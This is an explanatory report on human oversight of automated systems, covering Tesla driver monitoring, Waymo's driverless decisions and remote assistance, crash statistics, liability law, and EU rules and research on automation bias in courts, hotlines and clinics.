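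In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with torque-based monitoring for a month. Over more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot, they received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, and they usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. As the weeks passed, they learned how to satisfy the system, and fewer warnings escalated to a more urgent stage. But they also became more likely to look away, take both hands off the wheel or do something else around the time of a warning.

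Fourteen drivers are too few to say how common this is, and a camera would be harder to fool with a nudge. But even a perfect camera would detect only where a person is looking. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them still drove into the object while looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it.

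Unlike Vasquez, who did not see Herzberg until it was too late, these drivers saw the object and trusted the car. Their mistake is closer to automation bias. Eye tracking cannot correct it, and telling the drivers about the system's limits beforehand did not prevent it.

### How long it takes to take over

Even drivers who realise that the car needs help take time to respond. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of people taking over from automated driving, most of them in simulators. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for different situations ranged from under one second to almost 20. People were slower when they had been holding a phone or doing another task that needed their eyes. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had practised, and when a sound or vibration alerted them to take over.

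At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres a second. A driver who takes five seconds to take over therefore travels

5 s × 29 m/s = 145 m

before doing anything useful, which is longer than a football pitch. Stopping from that speed takes about another 60 metres of hard braking, so the driver needs to have begun responding some 205 metres before the hazard. At the 2.7-second average, the car would cover 78 metres before the driver acted and need about 138 metres in all.

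In 50 of the 109 Tesla crashes for which NHTSA timed the hazard's visibility, the driver could have seen the hazard for less than five seconds before impact. A driver who needed five seconds to take over would have hit it before braking. Someone already watching the road could respond much faster, which is why Level 2 systems depend on constant attention. A Level 3 system avoids part of the problem by alerting the driver in advance, but it has to detect that the driver will be needed while there is still time to respond, and a warning can come too late, as when Uber's car sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before impact.

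Drivers can take back the controls well before they can steer steadily. When Natasha Merat and colleagues tested drivers in a simulator in 2014, the drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control to steady their steering. A driver who grabs the wheel in two seconds may therefore count as having taken over and still drive badly around an obstacle.

### The recall and the verdict

In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every US car it had built with Autopilot, a little over two million. Tesla accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver. Under the update, drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose the use of automatic steering, according to text quoted by Teslarati.

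NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars as remedied, or 98.8 percent, but this figure does not measure whether the update made drivers more attentive. In April 2024 the regulator closed its original investigation, concluding that there had been a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and opened a new one into the recall itself. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars. These do not prove that the update failed, because nobody expected it to prevent every crash, and the document gives no mileage from which to calculate a crash rate. The document also says that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, which makes it a weak safeguard against inattentive drivers.

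In August 2025 a jury considered how to divide the blame for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

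The federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla liable for about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Nobody divided responsibility this way in the criminal cases after Tempe. Because civil courts can divide fault by percentage, they may be better placed to stop a driver from becoming a moral crumple zone, but drivers could still be prosecuted. NHPR describes a California driver who faced manslaughter charges after his Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people. It was believed to be the first felony case of its kind.

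### The position in late 2026

Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which makes turns and responds to traffic lights on city streets. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.88 million cars after reports that FSD had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) puts the total at 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the latest version would let drivers text while driving, depending on the traffic around them.

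A second investigation concerns how FSD responds when its cameras have poor visibility. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated it to the stage that usually comes before a recall, and KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the regulator found that the software failed to warn drivers when glare or fog obscured the cameras' view. A driver who relies on the car for warnings has little reason to look harder without one. The satellite receiver on the *Royal Majesty* similarly gave the ship's officers no obvious sign that they needed to start checking.

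Fatal crashes have continued. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes one in New Jersey that killed Phillip Eastman. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more. The public records of these crashes are redacted, so outsiders have difficulty telling what the car did or whether the driver had time to respond.

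A crash reported with the system "engaged" may also have happened after the driver took over or overrode it, because federal reporting rules count any crash in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. In June 2026 a Tesla in Texas crashed into a house and killed a grandmother, and people suspected its self-driving software. Investigators later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

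Tesla has started to operate cars without a supervising driver. On 3 September 2026, it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

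## Driverless cars that decide without a human check, 2017 to 2026

Tesla's Cybercab has no brake pedal, so a passenger who sees danger ahead cannot brake. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, began testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat on public roads near Phoenix in 2017, and opened a driverless taxi service to the public there in 2020. Its cars are Level 4, which means they do not rely on a human driver to take over. Nobody approves a turn or an emergency stop beforehand, or watches each car ready to intervene. People still make decisions about these cars, but mostly in advance and for the whole fleet.

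### One decision about a cyclist

Suppose a driverless car is following a cyclist at 25 mph, and a parked van blocks her side of the road ahead. She may pull out around the van or stop behind it, and the car must either overtake her or slow down.

The car first has to work out what is around it. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, collect the readings. Software combines these with a detailed map, identifies objects such as cyclists and vans, and tracks their positions over time. Uber's software in Tempe failed at this stage.

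The software then predicts where everyone will go. In a 2019 paper on a system called MultiPath, Yuning Chai and colleagues at Waymo and Google sorted recorded movements into a fixed set of typical paths. They trained a neural network to give each path a probability and to estimate how far the real movement might stray from it. Such a system might give the cyclist an 80 percent chance of pulling out and a 20 percent chance of stopping.

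Next the software generates possible paths for the car and compares them. In 2018 three Waymo researchers described ChauffeurNet, a network that learned to produce a path by imitating about 30 million examples of human driving. Imitation alone was not enough, so they added artificial mistakes to the training examples to teach the network to recover, and penalised it for collisions and driving off the road.

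A simple way to score a path is to multiply the cost of each possible outcome by its probability. Say that overtaking costs 100 if the cyclist pulls out and nothing if she stops, while slowing down costs 3 in either case because it delays the passenger. Overtaking then has an expected cost of

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

and the car slows down. It follows the chosen path for a fraction of a second, then repeats the whole process with new readings. If the cyclist brakes and the chance that she pulls out falls to 2 percent, the expected cost of overtaking falls to 2, and the car overtakes.

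With these numbers, the car overtakes whenever the chance is below 3 percent. If engineers raised the penalty for cutting off a cyclist to 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.3 percent. People choose the penalties, much as the bank's risk committee chose its 5 percent cut-off, but nobody decides what the car does about this particular cyclist. Real software learns much of this weighing from data, so there may be no single number for an engineer to point to or change.

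If a driverless car replans ten times a second, it makes 36,000 plans an hour. If a person took two seconds to approve each one, a car moving at about 25 mph would travel 22 metres before each answer, and it would take 20 people to keep up with one car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts its fleet's driving at over four million miles a week. At an average of 15 mph, that would be about 9.6 billion plans a week.

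Most of these replans change almost nothing, so a person could in principle approve only the important ones. But software would have to identify those, and emergency stops, which matter most, leave the least time for a person to approve them.

### Where people decide

Waymo's staff design and test the software, choose where and in what weather the cars may drive, and decide when to release or withdraw a version. In spring 2026 the company found that its cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads but then drive into it. Waymo had no permanent fix yet, so it tightened the weather limits and updated the cars' maps, according to the recall notice from NHTSA (2026).

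Problems in freeway construction zones led to another recall that June. A Waymo committee restricted freeway driving while engineers looked for the causes, and a separate safety board decided on 8 June to recall the cars. According to the report to NHTSA (2026), Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June.

These decisions can have unintended effects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why its cars started driving past stopped school buses. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that predicted other road users' intentions differently. With this software, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

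The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, a committee approved a fix on 30 October, and the last cars received it on 17 November. People found and corrected the fault, so human control worked in that sense, but it took eight weeks. The release put the same fault in 3,067 cars, whereas a human driver's bad habit endangers people around one car.

### What remote staff can do

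Driverless cars can also use remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere answer the car's questions while it keeps driving itself. US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about the practice on 3 February 2026. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of its remote staff were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

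According to Waymo's letter to Markey (2026), about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time, half of them in the United States, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. That level of staffing provides 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo gives more than 400,000 rides a week, which leaves less than two minutes of staff time per ride, so the staff could not be driving the cars even if the software allowed it.

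Waymo's remote workers do tasks that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. They do not watch particular cars. A car that sends a request keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo says most requests are resolved before anyone answers. The car can also refuse a suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, a remote worker proposed a route and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to ride into its path. This reverses the arrangement at the bank, where the software proposes and the officer can refuse.

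Remote staff cannot help a Waymo car avoid a collision. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad, and the staff member then needs seconds to understand the scene. Waymo has one tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

Other companies divide the work differently. Tesla says in its letter that, as a last resort, remote staff may take direct control of a car that has stopped or nearly stopped, and drive it at up to 10 mph. Staff at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's normal limits, which is closer to having a human in the loop. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says a truck that gets no answer from remote staff will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

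Waymo declined to publish how often its cars ask remote staff for help or how often the answer changes what the cars do, calling the figures trade secrets. Those figures would show how much real authority remote staff have. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained of "a stunning lack of transparency" across the industry. Cruise, a General Motors company that competed with Waymo, gave a rare indication in November 2023, when its chief executive said its cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. Cruise's driverless cars were already off the road by then because of a crash.

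### After the impact in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that the dragging probably injured her further.

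The software registered a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact, after which Cruise had programmed the car to get out of traffic. That rule is reasonable after a scrape with another car, since a vehicle stopped in a lane can cause a second crash, but it can be dangerous if the car misjudges the kind of collision. A human driver who had just seen a woman land in front of the car would have had a strong reason to stay still and look. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary in similar situations.

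A human check might have helped here, because the car had already stopped, and waiting for a person to look at the camera images would have been far less risky than waiting in the middle of an emergency. Yet Waymo told Markey in a letter that its own cars pull over after detecting a collision whether or not a remote worker has confirmed it, and did not explain there how the cars make sure nobody is underneath.

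In January 2026, a Waymo car that had been travelling at 17 mph hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Its software braked and stopped the car in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a remote worker in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

### When too many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

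The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests came in a spike. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the road for answers, which added to the congestion.

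Long delays can develop when cars request help faster than people can answer. Suppose 20 people are available and each request takes 20 seconds, so they can handle 60 requests a minute. If cars send 90 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait five minutes. On an ordinary day, requests are spread out because cars need help for mostly unrelated reasons, but a power cut can make hundreds of cars need help at once. An average response time of a few seconds is therefore weak evidence of how well remote assistance will work in an emergency.

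The stopped cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology research centre, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if software and remote staff treat each car separately.

Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and returned the cars to their depots in waves. It then announced an update that would let them cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). The company also promised better emergency procedures, but its technical remedy for the overloaded human check was to make the cars rely on it less. That makes sense for dark traffic lights, where the rule is clear and the cars had followed it thousands of times, but it does not establish how they will behave in an unfamiliar emergency. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance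 Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo had finished installing its school-bus fix. An empty Waymo car approached a bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus from the opposite direction. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

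Five cars with human drivers also passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained the worker's mistake. The worker may have had a poor view, hurried, or misread the scene. The worker was not one of Waymo's overseas staff, which rules out one popular explanation.

Officially, the remote worker only gave information and the car made the decision, but the worker's answer seems to have determined what the car did. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the software had formal authority, but the worker had real authority over that one choice. The software could reject the worker's advice, but this did not help, because its query was about the very fact it would have needed in order to do so. It would have been safer for the car to keep waiting until the stop arms folded away.

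Waymo cars could pass a school bus for at least two reasons. In autumn 2025 the software misjudged whether the car was in the bus's way. In January a person gave a wrong answer, an error that correcting the software fault would not prevent.

People could also have kept the cars away from school buses. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating when students usually travelled to and from school, and NHTSA asked the company whether it would. The January incident happened at 7:55 a.m. Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

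In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars to determine whether Waymo's fix for school-bus violations had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had documented six. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

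### Comparing the cars with human drivers

Individual failures cannot show whether driverless cars are more dangerous than the drivers they replace. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo counts their crashes regardless of fault and compares the total with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Almost all the figures below are for crashes that injured someone. The intervals come from applying a standard Poisson calculation to Waymo's counts and treating the human figure as exact.

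| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes with an injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| All crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

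The smallest reduction in the table is for rear-end crashes, where the driver behind often fails to stop. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often.

Their study is a useful check because it does not depend on Waymo's choice of benchmark. They read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than human drivers'. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81 percent for injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

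The two comparisons agree less well on individual cities. IIHS found 35 percent fewer reportable crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo counts 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. The figures differ partly because they cover different periods and kinds of crash, and partly because they use different benchmarks. IIHS used human crash rates for whole urban areas. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

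Waymo also raises the figure for human drivers to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number of crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would shrink from 82 percent to about 74 percent.

A more difficult objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and many old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It cites an insurance study that compared its cars with recent models over 25 million miles and found 90 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars. Because the study used recent models, it addresses the objection about old cars, but not the one about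 drunk drivers.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Among crashes that met the study's severity threshold, someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless ones and 66 percent of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44 percent, which closed about 42 percent of the gap. These figures measure how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 percent.

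The data cover city streets without freeways or much snow. Quartz (2026) reports the related criticism that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. There is no separate result for deaths. The US average is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused around three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, too few to support a precise comparison.

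Waymo's figures also combine results from years of different software versions. The August 2025 release shows that one update can create a new fault across the fleet, and a good record with earlier versions does not rule that out. Crash rates also leave out incidents without a collision, such as a car passing a school bus or blocking a street in a power cut. Other American companies do not publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's record does not show how safe their cars are.

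Allowing for those limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same kinds of street. No human approves the cars' individual driving decisions, so this evidence counts against the assumption that removing the person must make a system less safe.

### From the driver to the company

The number of driverless cars is growing quickly. NHTSA's November inquiry covered 2,895 Waymo cars, nearly three-quarters of those the company owned, which implies a fleet of about 3,900. Claims Journal has reported plans for 20,000. Tesla's driverless service is much smaller. In China, Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Its competitors Pony.ai and WeRide each had roughly 1,000 driverless taxis around the end of that year.

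Traffic law usually punishes the driver, and these cars have none. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, a California law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead. The company must forward the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. The same law lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to comply within two minutes. California also sets training requirements for remote staff.

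A permit gives the state more power over a company than a traffic fine does. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the company's crash, partly because, the state said, Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the only person prosecuted was the operator in the driver's seat.

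Britain has gone further in writing the change into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company called an "authorised self-driving entity" must answer for how each authorised self-driving car drives. A person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving while it drives itself. That person still has duties such as insuring the car, and must take over if the car gives a proper warning. A licensed operator must oversee the car on journeys without a user-in-charge. The regulator can fine companies or withdraw their authorisation, and a company and its senior managers can be prosecuted for hiding safety information from it.

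Under a British law from 2018, the car's insurer pays injured people first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so injured people do not have to prove which line of code was at fault. The government planned to have the 2024 Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

The Act also sets a higher standard than the American crash comparisons. Its safety principles must be designed to make cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a group that excludes the drunk and distracted drivers in Waymo's benchmark. A company whose cars are much safer than the average driver could still have to show that they are safe enough.

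Moving responsibility to the company means the person in the driver's seat is no longer a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little control over, but remote staff could take that person's place. Blaming only the worker in Michigan who gave a wrong answer about a school bus would overlook Waymo's decisions. The company chose to have the car send a question to remote staff, wrote the question, set the staffing and let a single "No" send a stopped car past a bus with its stop arms out.

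## Human sign-off in public offices, courts and hospitals, 2016 to 2026

Many rules let companies and public bodies use software for decisions on loans, welfare benefits and prison sentences only if a person makes the final decision. Lawmakers have been less strict about driverless cars, and no law requires a person to approve each turn that one makes.

### What European law counts as an automated decision

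The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union adopted in 2016. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if the person explicitly agrees, if it is necessary for a contract with them, or if a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can challenge the decision.

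Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies if a bank's software refuses a loan by itself, but if a credit officer clicks "refuse" on the software's advice, the bank can argue that it does not.

A German case tested a version of that argument. A lender turned down a woman, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but would not reveal how it weighed the factors behind it. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision because any harm came from the independent choice of whoever used the score.

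The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), disagreed. It ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to offer a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, the judges relied on the German court's account that lenders refused applicants with poor scores in almost every case. The judges also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency that calculated the score would escape the rule, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

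In economists' terms, the lender had formal authority, but the court looked at who had real authority. The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. An agency whose scores determine the outcome of nearly every application is covered, but one whose customers overrule it a third of the time might not be, and the agency does not control how often they do so.

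### Article 14 and its new timetable

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used for credit scoring, welfare, policing and the courts. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Makers must also enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which Article 14 calls "automation bias".

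Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. When Skitka and colleagues taught students about it, the students followed bad advice less often but missed just as many problems that the computer had failed to flag. Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are better than a joint one, though both people may still see the same misleading match.

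None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act a few weeks before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

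The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not change the wording of Article 14, but they allow the European Commission to limit how far it applies to some regulated products if other EU law protects people equally well. The rules cover systems already in use when they take effect only if the systems' design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless. In 2029, a private bank could therefore still be using an old scoring system that Article 14 does not cover.

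### Green's case against relying on an overseer

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these rules would fail to protect people even if all of them were in force and everyone obeyed them. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does, fourteen stress that officials are free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight.

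An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee simply click to approve them. Letting officials override a system's advice helps only if they do so in the right cases, and Green cites evidence that they often choose badly. Judges in several parts of the United States have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging about three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

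None of the documents defines "meaningful" oversight, but they broadly agree that the overseer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green responds that people who can disagree often do so in the wrong cases, that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that automation bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check.

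Green's second criticism is that these rules make bad systems seem legitimate. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to consult one that may not change any.

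An overseer also gives an agency someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man based on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed sloppy detective work. The detective could have investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to give detectives that system.

Green wants the main check on an algorithm to come before a government agency adopts it, and does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone. The agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. It would then publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. If an algorithm needed constant correction, Green would have the agency improve it or drop it.

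### Replies to Green

The EDPS shares much of this pessimism but concludes, more mildly, that oversight can work if organisations structure it carefully. One of its examples is also relevant to Green's alternative. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's outside advisory group had no power to alter the algorithm, and when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements. The example shows that oversight by a committee can also be a formality. Green's proposal guards against this by making approval a condition of use, but whoever gives the approval needs expertise and a willingness to refuse.

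The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that besides catching errors, people in the loop can give reasons, treat the person affected with dignity, or take responsibility for the outcome. Evidence about accuracy does not refute this argument. A defendant may reasonably want a judge to hear her even if software would predict her behaviour better.

But an overseer with no real choice may not be able to carry the responsibility either. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, software blocked none, two, four or five of the six possible actions as unsafe. People left with a single action chose better, since it was normally the right one, but they felt less responsible when the drone crashed. People left with two or four actions felt as responsible as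 those with all six, but chose no better. The software improved decisions only when it left people no real choice, and it is unclear what the overseer contributed in that case.

Green's argument also depends on what oversight is compared with. An overseer who misses most errors may still be better than no overseer, and an official may still judge better with an imperfect algorithm's advice than without it.

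### Risk scores in court and on a child-abuse hotline

Some of Green's evidence comes from his own experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In 2019 they asked more than 500 online workers to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Some of the workers saw an algorithm's risk score. The score made their estimates more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's, and the workers could not tell how accurate they or the algorithm were. Scores also tended to raise estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for white ones.

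Another experiment, with 2,140 participants in 2021, found that a risk score can alter a decision even when it correctly informs people about the risk. In one part, participants decided whether to grant government loans for home repairs. Those who saw a score became more cautious about risk in general, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 percent, although no official had decided to make the programme less generous. An auditor who checked only whether the scores were accurate would have missed the change.

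Online workers lack the training and responsibility of judges. One of the best studies of professionals reached a more hopeful result. Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. Software estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, and shows this as a score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the scores it showed staff.

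Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions. The staff changed their decisions after the county introduced the software, so they were not simply ignoring it. Yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The fault was an accident, so the staff were doing their ordinary work with real families, which few laboratory studies can match. But a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the software would have shown when working properly, whether or not it was accurate about the child. The staff also did not catch every error, and this is one office. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can never catch a system's errors. Staff knew what the caller had alleged, which the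 software did not use, so an implausible score could clash with something they had just heard.

### Wrong advice in the clinic

Doctors have more training than hotline staff, but they often judge the same image or recording as the AI. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

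| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

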